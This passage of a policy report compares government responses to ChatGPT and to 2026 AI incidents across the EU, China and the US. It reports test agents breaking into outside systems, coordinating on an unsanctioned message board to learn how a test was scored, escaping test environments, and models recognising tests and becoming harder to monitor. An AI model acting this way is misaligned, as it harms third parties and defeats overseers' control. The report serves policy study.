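| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
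| Evaluate the model and test it with simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

The last column covers the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by their training compute. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the large-scale harms their providers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This goes well beyond the 2021 proposal, whose high-risk uses included hiring, credit scoring and policing.

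The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other groups helped draft. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the Act's duties and find another way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta declined, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

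### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, could only engage with companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). However, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

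The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

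In those incidents, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Before August, the Office could only have asked for more voluntary cooperation.

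The investigation has also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act covers products on the market but not models used only for research, development or prototyping. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' tests. If they are right, the EU could regulate a model after its release but would have little power over dangerous experiments before then. The Commission could still argue that a provider's duty to manage a released model's risks includes how it tests that model, but this argument wouldn't apply to a model that the company never releases.

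Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the legal text does. Uuk puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125, which is a small number to supervise every general-purpose model sold in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began.

### Adaptation or panic?

Risto Uuk and Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, disagree about how ChatGPT affected it. Uuk thinks the EU adapted successfully. He says critics had identified the gap in 2021, governments were already working on it, and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". The EU then revised its bill and created an office that could keep updating the details.

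Mazzini thinks ChatGPT made the law worse. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay strongly critical of the Act, retells the account he gave to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. In this retelling, the sudden attention created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios. The terms of the Parliament and Commission were due to end in 2024, and politicians wanted to show voters that they had acted. So they added a new section to a nearly finished law when they should have started a separate, more careful process. They also kept the old risk categories, which the Commission had designed for a world without generative AI. Mazzini now doubts that governments should regulate AI as a technology at all, and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps.

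Both men have a stake in the answer. Uuk helped to shape the general-purpose rules, and lawmakers altered Mazzini's original design. The dates support Uuk on one point, since the Council already had general-purpose provisions when ChatGPT appeared. Mazzini's complaint about the structure is also partly right. As Gstrein and colleagues point out, a model that can do almost anything does not fit naturally into a scheme that sorts AI by what it is for. The final law has two schemes side by side, and companies that build a high-risk product on someone else's model have to deal with both.

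Uuk and Mazzini agree more than it seems about cause and effect. Both think the EU would have passed some AI law anyway, and that ChatGPT's arrival gave the rules for general-purpose models an urgency they had lacked. Uuk thinks this was good because the danger was real and the proposal had missed it. Mazzini mainly objects to the haste. Someone could accept his whole account of the process and still think the evaluation and reporting duties were worth having.

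### China's Interim Measures

China was quicker. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. In July, it and six other national agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and apply to services that companies offer to the public in China.

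Some of the duties resemble European rules. Providers must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information, label synthetic images and video, and handle complaints. When a model generates illegal content, providers must stop it and may have to retrain the model. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the government.

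Other duties serve the political system. Generated content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. A chatbot that wrote a persuasive essay in favour of multi-party elections could get its provider into trouble without endangering anyone. The measures are clearly stricter regulation and a direct response to chatbots, but they are limited evidence that language models have made governments more aware of the dangers of powerful AI.

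The regulator also softened its first draft, which would have required generated content to be true and accurate. No developer of a language model could guarantee that. The final version asks providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts companies and research institutes that don't offer their systems to the public. Roughly the opposite happened in Europe, where the rules for general-purpose models grew as the bill advanced.

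China had also begun regulating AI before ChatGPT. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, its regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covered AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The regulators could have applied many of these rules to a chatbot without writing new ones.

### American bills and Biden's order

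The first result in the United States was many more AI-related bills. The number in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440%, and passed 14 of them. Several of the new state laws covered particular uses, such as police software, automated profiling and deepfakes in political advertising, while others set up groups to study AI. The response looks a lot like the one to mass shootings, with many bills but no comprehensive law from Congress.

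President Biden therefore acted without Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023 gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, including work on safety standards, discrimination and the effects of AI on workers. For AI companies, the most important part was a reporting duty based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of models above a very high level of training compute had to tell the government what they were training and how they were protecting it, and share the results of their safety tests.

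This rule was binding but light. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the order set no standard that a model had to pass. A developer whose tests found something alarming had to report it but could then carry on. The order was also weak because any later president could cancel it with a signature, whereas repealing a statute would have taken a vote in both houses of Congress.

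### The retreat

California came closest to enacting a strict American AI law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it in August. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

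OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several prominent Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's cost and size were a poor guide to its danger, since a smaller, specialised model could be just as harmful, and that the law might give the public false confidence. His argument is a serious objection to how the bill chose its targets, but a less convincing reason to leave the largest models without comparable rules. California passed a milder law on those models a year later. Around the time of the veto, Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and the disclosure of training data, so he was willing to regulate AI, but mostly for harms that people could already see.

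Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have required the companies to report regularly, but had not finished it. On 23 January Trump signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, directing officials to look for anything done under Biden's order that might stand in the way.

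In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1, with many Republicans unwilling to give up their states' powers. Supporters tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill later that year. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. His executive order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing new ones.

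Congress could preempt state AI rules without deregulating if it replaced them with a strict national standard. The 2025 proposal would have removed state duties without replacing them, just after the federal government had dropped its own.

The EU also partly retreated when it amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) explains that companies selling AI for high-risk uses such as recruitment now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties remain, and the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* mentions that the amendments also add limits on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

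Regnier's September statement that the Act was "fully enforced" was therefore too strong. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows the law taking full effect in 2028.

The delay has disappointed both people who think the Act is too strict and people who want it enforced. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness shaped much of this debate, had urged the EU to suspend the high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the Omnibus gave the EU more time without fixing what was wrong. One delay can also lead to another, and a company that expects more delays has less reason to prepare.

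The EU postponed much of the part of the AI Act it had planned before ChatGPT, but kept the timetable for the chapter on general-purpose models. If that chapter had been a product of temporary panic, one might expect the reverse. The high-risk duties were probably postponed because they affect thousands of European employers, hospitals and manufacturers, and the technical standards they were waiting for were late. The general-purpose chapter mainly affects a few large companies, most of them American, which had already had a code of practice for a year.

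The wider retreat had several causes. Companies that would have to pay for the rules had time to organise against them. Governments became more worried about falling behind the United States or China, and the US administration changed. The public stayed interested in AI, but through 2024 most people knew language models as useful, sometimes unreliable assistants. Someone who had expected a catastrophe in 2023 could easily conclude a year later that the fears had been exaggerated.

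### What if there had been no ChatGPT?

Without ChatGPT, another popular chatbot would probably have appeared before long. Google had already built one called LaMDA and held it back, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost ready. So the more useful question is what governments would have done if the public had discovered chatbots a year or two later.

China's rules would have changed least without ChatGPT. Its regulators were already writing rules for synthetic content, and they had strong reasons of their own to control any service that millions of citizens talk to. They would presumably have written something like the Interim Measures whenever Chinese companies launched chatbots.

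ChatGPT had more influence on Biden's order. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, but it was non-binding and dealt mainly with privacy, discrimination and automated decisions. Without the alarm about AI in 2023, a president probably would not have used a defence law to demand safety tests from chatbot companies. The order is therefore good evidence that a language model can prompt a new rule, though not that the rule will survive an election.

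Timing matters more for the EU. Without ChatGPT, the Act would almost certainly still have passed, with its rules for high-risk uses and some duties for general-purpose systems similar to those in the Council's text. A separate tier for the most capable models would have been much less likely. Before ChatGPT it had advocates but not enough votes, and even at the height of public interest three of the largest member states tried to weaken it. This is close to what Kingdon meant by a policy window. Campaigners had a problem and a partial solution ready, and ChatGPT created the political conditions for it while the bill could still be amended. If chatbots had become popular in 2025 instead, supporters of the tier would have had to reopen a finished law just as Draghi was asking the EU to suspend part of it.

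## Did dangerous capabilities and real incidents move governments further?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell freely, and in July agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. These events were more like the accidents that political scientists study than ChatGPT's release was, so they are a second and in some ways better test of the wake-up claim.

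### A restricted model and a break-in

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers value such flaws because nobody has fixed them yet. Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

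This alarm had a factual basis, though companies have an interest in making their products sound formidable. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that Mythos had made finding flaws much easier in practice.

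Unlike ChatGPT, which anyone could try, Mythos Preview was available to hardly anyone outside the security field. Officials seem to have learned about it largely through briefings and meetings with the companies, so the government could become alarmed before voters did.

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

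OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and other companies soon reported incidents of their own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from Anthropic's test environments and entered outside systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

The break-in at a software platform met some of the criteria on the campaigners' checklist for warning shots but not others. The companies themselves said that AI was responsible, and members of Congress already had bills waiting. But the break-in was hardly visceral, and it gave television crews little to film.

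### The order of 2 June

The White House reacted to Mythos within weeks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration as having spent its first year systematically dismantling Biden's safety efforts. By late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director was meeting with technology companies about Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to have the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments use. The leading AI companies cooperated, partly because they hoped to avoid something harsher.

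Officials disagreed about how far to go. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises a Politico report that describes three camps. The investor David Sacks wanted to leave companies free to innovate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because he feared that foreign adversaries would turn models like Mythos into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their new models.

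Bessent and Wiles largely got what they wanted, but only after the plan was scaled back. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that Trump was due to sign a later version on 21 May but backed out that day, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed the order in private on 2 June. By then the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico calling the change the AI industry's "latest victory".

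The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered, with the help of a classified benchmark. Under one clause, the order's section on the framework cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

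Most of the remaining provisions deal with protecting government computers, coordinating the repair of software flaws and prosecuting people who hack with AI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security and gave broader AI safety a much lower priority. The government was responding to the hacking ability that Mythos had demonstrated, and little in the order suggests that the model also made officials worry about loss of control.

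Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the vulnerabilities had been a "massive wake-up call". He and the Republican senator Josh Hawley thought the government had recognized the danger but done too little about it, and both asked Congress to make the protections mandatory.

### Two releases that waited for officials

The voluntary approach lasted ten days before the government imposed a much stricter rule. In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted version for consumers, Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly block only foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone,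 as Fortune (2026) reported that night.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says officials were alarmed because, according to press reports, another American company had told them that researchers could get around the model's safeguards and reach its full hacking abilities. The Commerce Department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology, which it had never applied to an AI model in this way.

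The legal basis was doubtful. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no underlying technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to let it regulate remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Just Security, a legal publication, had already argued that the administration couldn't lawfully impose a licensing scheme unless a statute authorized it. The department claimed that export law gave it that authority, but no court had agreed when the firm wrote its analysis.

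Two weeks after the first letter, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement of the limited release with "Bad news".

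On 7 July, the Trump administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for GPT 5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the model went on general release two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

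Critics with very different politics say that this amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the scheme a de facto and involuntary system of preapproval on the day of the limited launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. Adam Conner wrote that article and a similar one in Lawfare, so the two count as one opinion. According to Conner, OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market and could infer what might happen if it refused.

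They are right about June and July, when two companies had models ready and the public got them only when officials agreed. But a licensing system normally also has a published standard, a duty to apply and a way to appeal, and this arrangement has none that outsiders can see. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only the participating companies would see the finished framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Officials also told the federal unit that tests AI models to stop publishing its reports while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible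 Time*.

This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials still decide when models come out. GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the delay before its release to extra safety testing by OpenAI, which also limited the model's strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic had likewise restricted Mythos Preview in April before anyone in government asked. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a staged release alone whether it reflects official pressure or the company's own caution.

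The review is best described as a veto the government can threaten at its discretion. This can be worse for companies than a licence. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) complains of "vibe policymaking" conducted deal by deal without a clear standard. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the next president could undo such measures as easily as this one made them. Conner worries more about favouritism. If outsiders can't see the criteria, an administration could hold back one company's model and let a friendlier competitor release its own.

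### The September accord

After the summer's break-ins, the administration again asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This report uses "super intelligence" in its older, much narrower sense.

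As Mascellino explains, each company is supposed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team to test whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members to oversee the rest and see that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer includes making sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which is the clearest sign that the incidents influenced the text. The June order was about people using AI to hack, while the accord at least covers the possibility that a model might do so without being asked.

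The accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president presented the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them as a strength (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord does allow that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

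The accord also had no dates at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment to board review is weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

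These dates are an improvement, because journalists can now ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine under the accord. The accord isn't stricter regulation by the test this report applies to company promises.

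Officials responded more harshly to the threat of misuse in June than to the actual break-ins in July. One likely reason is that they feared foreign intelligence services would use Mythos, and they could use export law against foreign threats. They had no equally convenient way to act against an American company whose own test had gone wrong. The president's attitude probably mattered too, since he could worry about Chinese hackers without accepting that AI might escape human control.

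### Congress in September

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a burst of cooperation between the parties the following week. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced AI. They wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

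Hawley had introduced their bill a year earlier, in September 2025, and the two shocks since then had given him a much better argument for it. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs also promote existing proposals when events strengthen the case for them, and the oil-liability bill was in a similar position before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Ted Lieu, who had introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT in 2023, now had a more serious proposal. He and a Republican colleague wanted to require a human-operated "kill switch" in powerful models.

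But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had settled on a plan and that no bill had enough support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He feared that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Several senators said that Senate Republicans hardly discussed AI regulation at that week's policy lunch.

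Some Republicans disagreed with the president, and AI doesn't yet divide the parties as clearly as guns do. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but publicly doubted whether it would make any progress. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at the same event in Washington.

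Supporters of regulation were also divided, mainly over preemption. The broadest House bill, the Frontier Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among some Democrats and safety advocates. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. Republicans tended to want one national rule, so including preemption to try to win their votes could easily lose Cantwell's.

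Solender suggests that the parties can still work together in a crisis, citing laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns from 2021 and 2022. Two of these laws mostly spent public money, which let legislators announce new bridges or factories at home. An AI safety bill would offer no such projects and would restrict an industry, which is harder to agree on than spending.

Congress's rules made AI legislation harder to pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Trump could veto whatever passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Time was also short, because the House was about to leave for six weeks and return after the midterm elections in November. Bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. By 4 December, none of the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI had become law, according to Transformer's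 *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The elections also gave the companies a chance to spend money. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, was starting with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI, which is consistent with preferring promises over laws. Kahn's findings on environmental votes suggest that members who depend on corporate donors are the least likely to vote for restrictions after a disaster, though we can't tell from the money how any particular member would have voted.

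Public opinion is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, 80% of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation. Because the question combined safety with data security, someone worried only about identity theft could have chosen the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. The poll also came before Mythos, so it can't show whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind. Support was already at 80% and had little room to grow, but people could still have come to feel more strongly about AI or to let it decide their vote, which the question didn't measure.

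Lieu was already planning for the next Congress. He had privately proposed a bipartisan AI committee to Democratic leaders in case their party won the House.

### Comparing the two responses

The four measures of strictness give a more useful comparison than the number of announcements.

| | United States after ChatGPT, 2022–25 | United States after Mythos and the break-ins, April to early December 2026 |
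|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hearings, a presidential order and much more news coverage | Direct involvement by the president, the Treasury and the security agencies; warnings from senators in both parties |
| Bills | AI bills in Congress roughly doubled in a year | Several bipartisan safety bills, some of them older than the shocks |
| Binding rules | A federal reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months; some state laws | No new federal statute; a licence requirement for one company's models, lifted after 18 days |
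| Enforcement | The federal government blocked no model's release | Officials took two models off the market, delayed a third and negotiated changes to it; California sued OpenAI |

Governments plainly gave AI more attention in 2026 than in 2023. The comparison is harder in the last two rows. Biden's reporting duty was mild and covered every developer above its threshold. The Commerce Department's letter was severe, but it covered only one company. If strictness means the power to stop a dangerous release, 2026 went further, since no earlier administration had stopped one. But at the end of the summer, companies had no lasting federal duty that they hadn't had in the spring, so 2023 went further if strictness means lasting duties.

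States kept passing AI laws while Congress stalled. Illinois passed a law in July requiring outside audits of the largest developers. But California and New York had already enacted their main frontier AI laws in 2025, so Mythos can't have prompted those laws.

California also made the most direct legal response to the Hugging Face break-in when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If the state wins, developers everywhere will have reason to contain their tests better, even if Congress never legislates, but a loss may expose a gap in the law, as the Commission's investigation of OpenAI may do in Europe.

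Europe's experience shows that laws written in response to one shock can give regulators powers to use in the next. The European Commission could formally demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because lawmakers had written the AI Act's general-purpose chapter during the alarm of 2023. The United States had no binding federal rule left from that period, so officials had to improvise with export law when Mythos arrived.

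### Which events caused which responses?

There is good evidence that Mythos led to the June order. The meetings began within weeks of Anthropic's announcement and addressed Mythos by name, and the administration reversed a policy it had followed for over a year. No election or staff revolt explains the timing as well as Mythos does.

The letter of 12 June is a less certain case, because the government already had a quarrel with Anthropic. Conner recounts that the Defense Department had been fighting in court since February to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. He thinks the controls may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them, but that this one had given people little reason to trust its motives. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against pure retaliation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House.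 Still, OpenAI was asked to delay a launch, while Anthropic was forced to switch off its product, and the quarrel may partly explain the difference.

The causes of September's activity are even harder to separate. Disclosures of break-ins continued from July into that month, the employees' warnings came at the end of that period, and the election was eight weeks away. People were also worried about their jobs and angry about new data centres. Solender dates the burst of bipartisan activity from the employees' warnings, while Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cites the break-ins. Both could be right. AI company employees had published warnings before, including in June 2024, and Congress passed nothing in response. The break-ins may have made the new warnings easier to believe, and the warnings may have helped people interpret the break-ins.

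Politicians' stated reasons don't establish whether dangerous capabilities and incidents moved governments further, because a senator who is mainly worried about job losses or an election can still cite a hacking incident as the more respectable reason. A better test would be how governments respond to a similar incident in a year with no election and no resignations.

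## Why would stronger AI need stricter control than today's models?

If future AI systems were only about as dangerous as the models behind the break-ins of 2026, ordinary law on hacking, negligence and product safety might be enough. The strict-control claim is about systems that don't exist yet, so no incident so far can settle it. It depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The harm an AI system could do grows with its capability.
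2. Some of that harm can't be undone.
3. Developers don't bear the full cost of the harm.
4. Competition rewards haste.
5. People find it harder to check a system that outperforms them.

If more capable systems can do permanent harm, a single mistake could be extremely damaging. Companies might take that risk anyway if most of the harm would fall on outsiders and rivals are close behind. And if people can't check a system well, a regulator can't simply wait for signs of trouble before stepping in.

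### Which premises have evidence behind them?

There is good evidence that the potential harm from AI has so far grown with its capability. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that rapid advances expand both the uses of language models and the harm they could do. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

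But greater potential harm doesn't necessarily mean greater expected harm. Bengio and colleagues explain that people can lose control of an AI system only if it is able to undermine control, is inclined to do so, and has the access it needs. Greater capability guarantees only the first. A more capable model might be better behaved, and its owners can deny it access to systems such as the power grid. Whether the total risk rises depends on whether behaviour and safeguards improve as fast as capability, which can only be predicted.

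Permanence matters because governments usually learn to regulate a technology by trial and error, as the United States did after Three Mile Island, and this works only if society can recover from the error. Nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019): "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Some harms are clearly permanent, but the claim that AI will cause permanent harm on a huge scale is a forecast.

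The premise about costs is standard economics. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than their company, so their own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If the release brings in more than that, it is a good bet for them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that many aspects of safety are roughly public goods, which markets undersupply, and raises the possibility of an AI danger tax similar to a carbon tax. Taxes and lawsuits could do a lot to limit moderate harms, but they do less to limit a disaster that would bankrupt the company that caused it.

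Evidence that competition rewards haste is more mixed. Bengio and colleagues say that organisations deploying AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Anthropic described something close to an example in September 2026, in its assessment of its models' break-ins. The company had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with and one without exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries. In some of these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, though the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably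 made the model behave worse.

Anthropic also doubted at the time that the exercises worked, so this isn't a clear case of racing. But customers can tell within minutes that a model is annoying to use, and may never notice that it is slightly more reckless. Companies competing for customers therefore have a constant reason to fix annoying behavior before reckless behavior. Competition between states may add to this pressure.

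People already have some trouble checking AI systems. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

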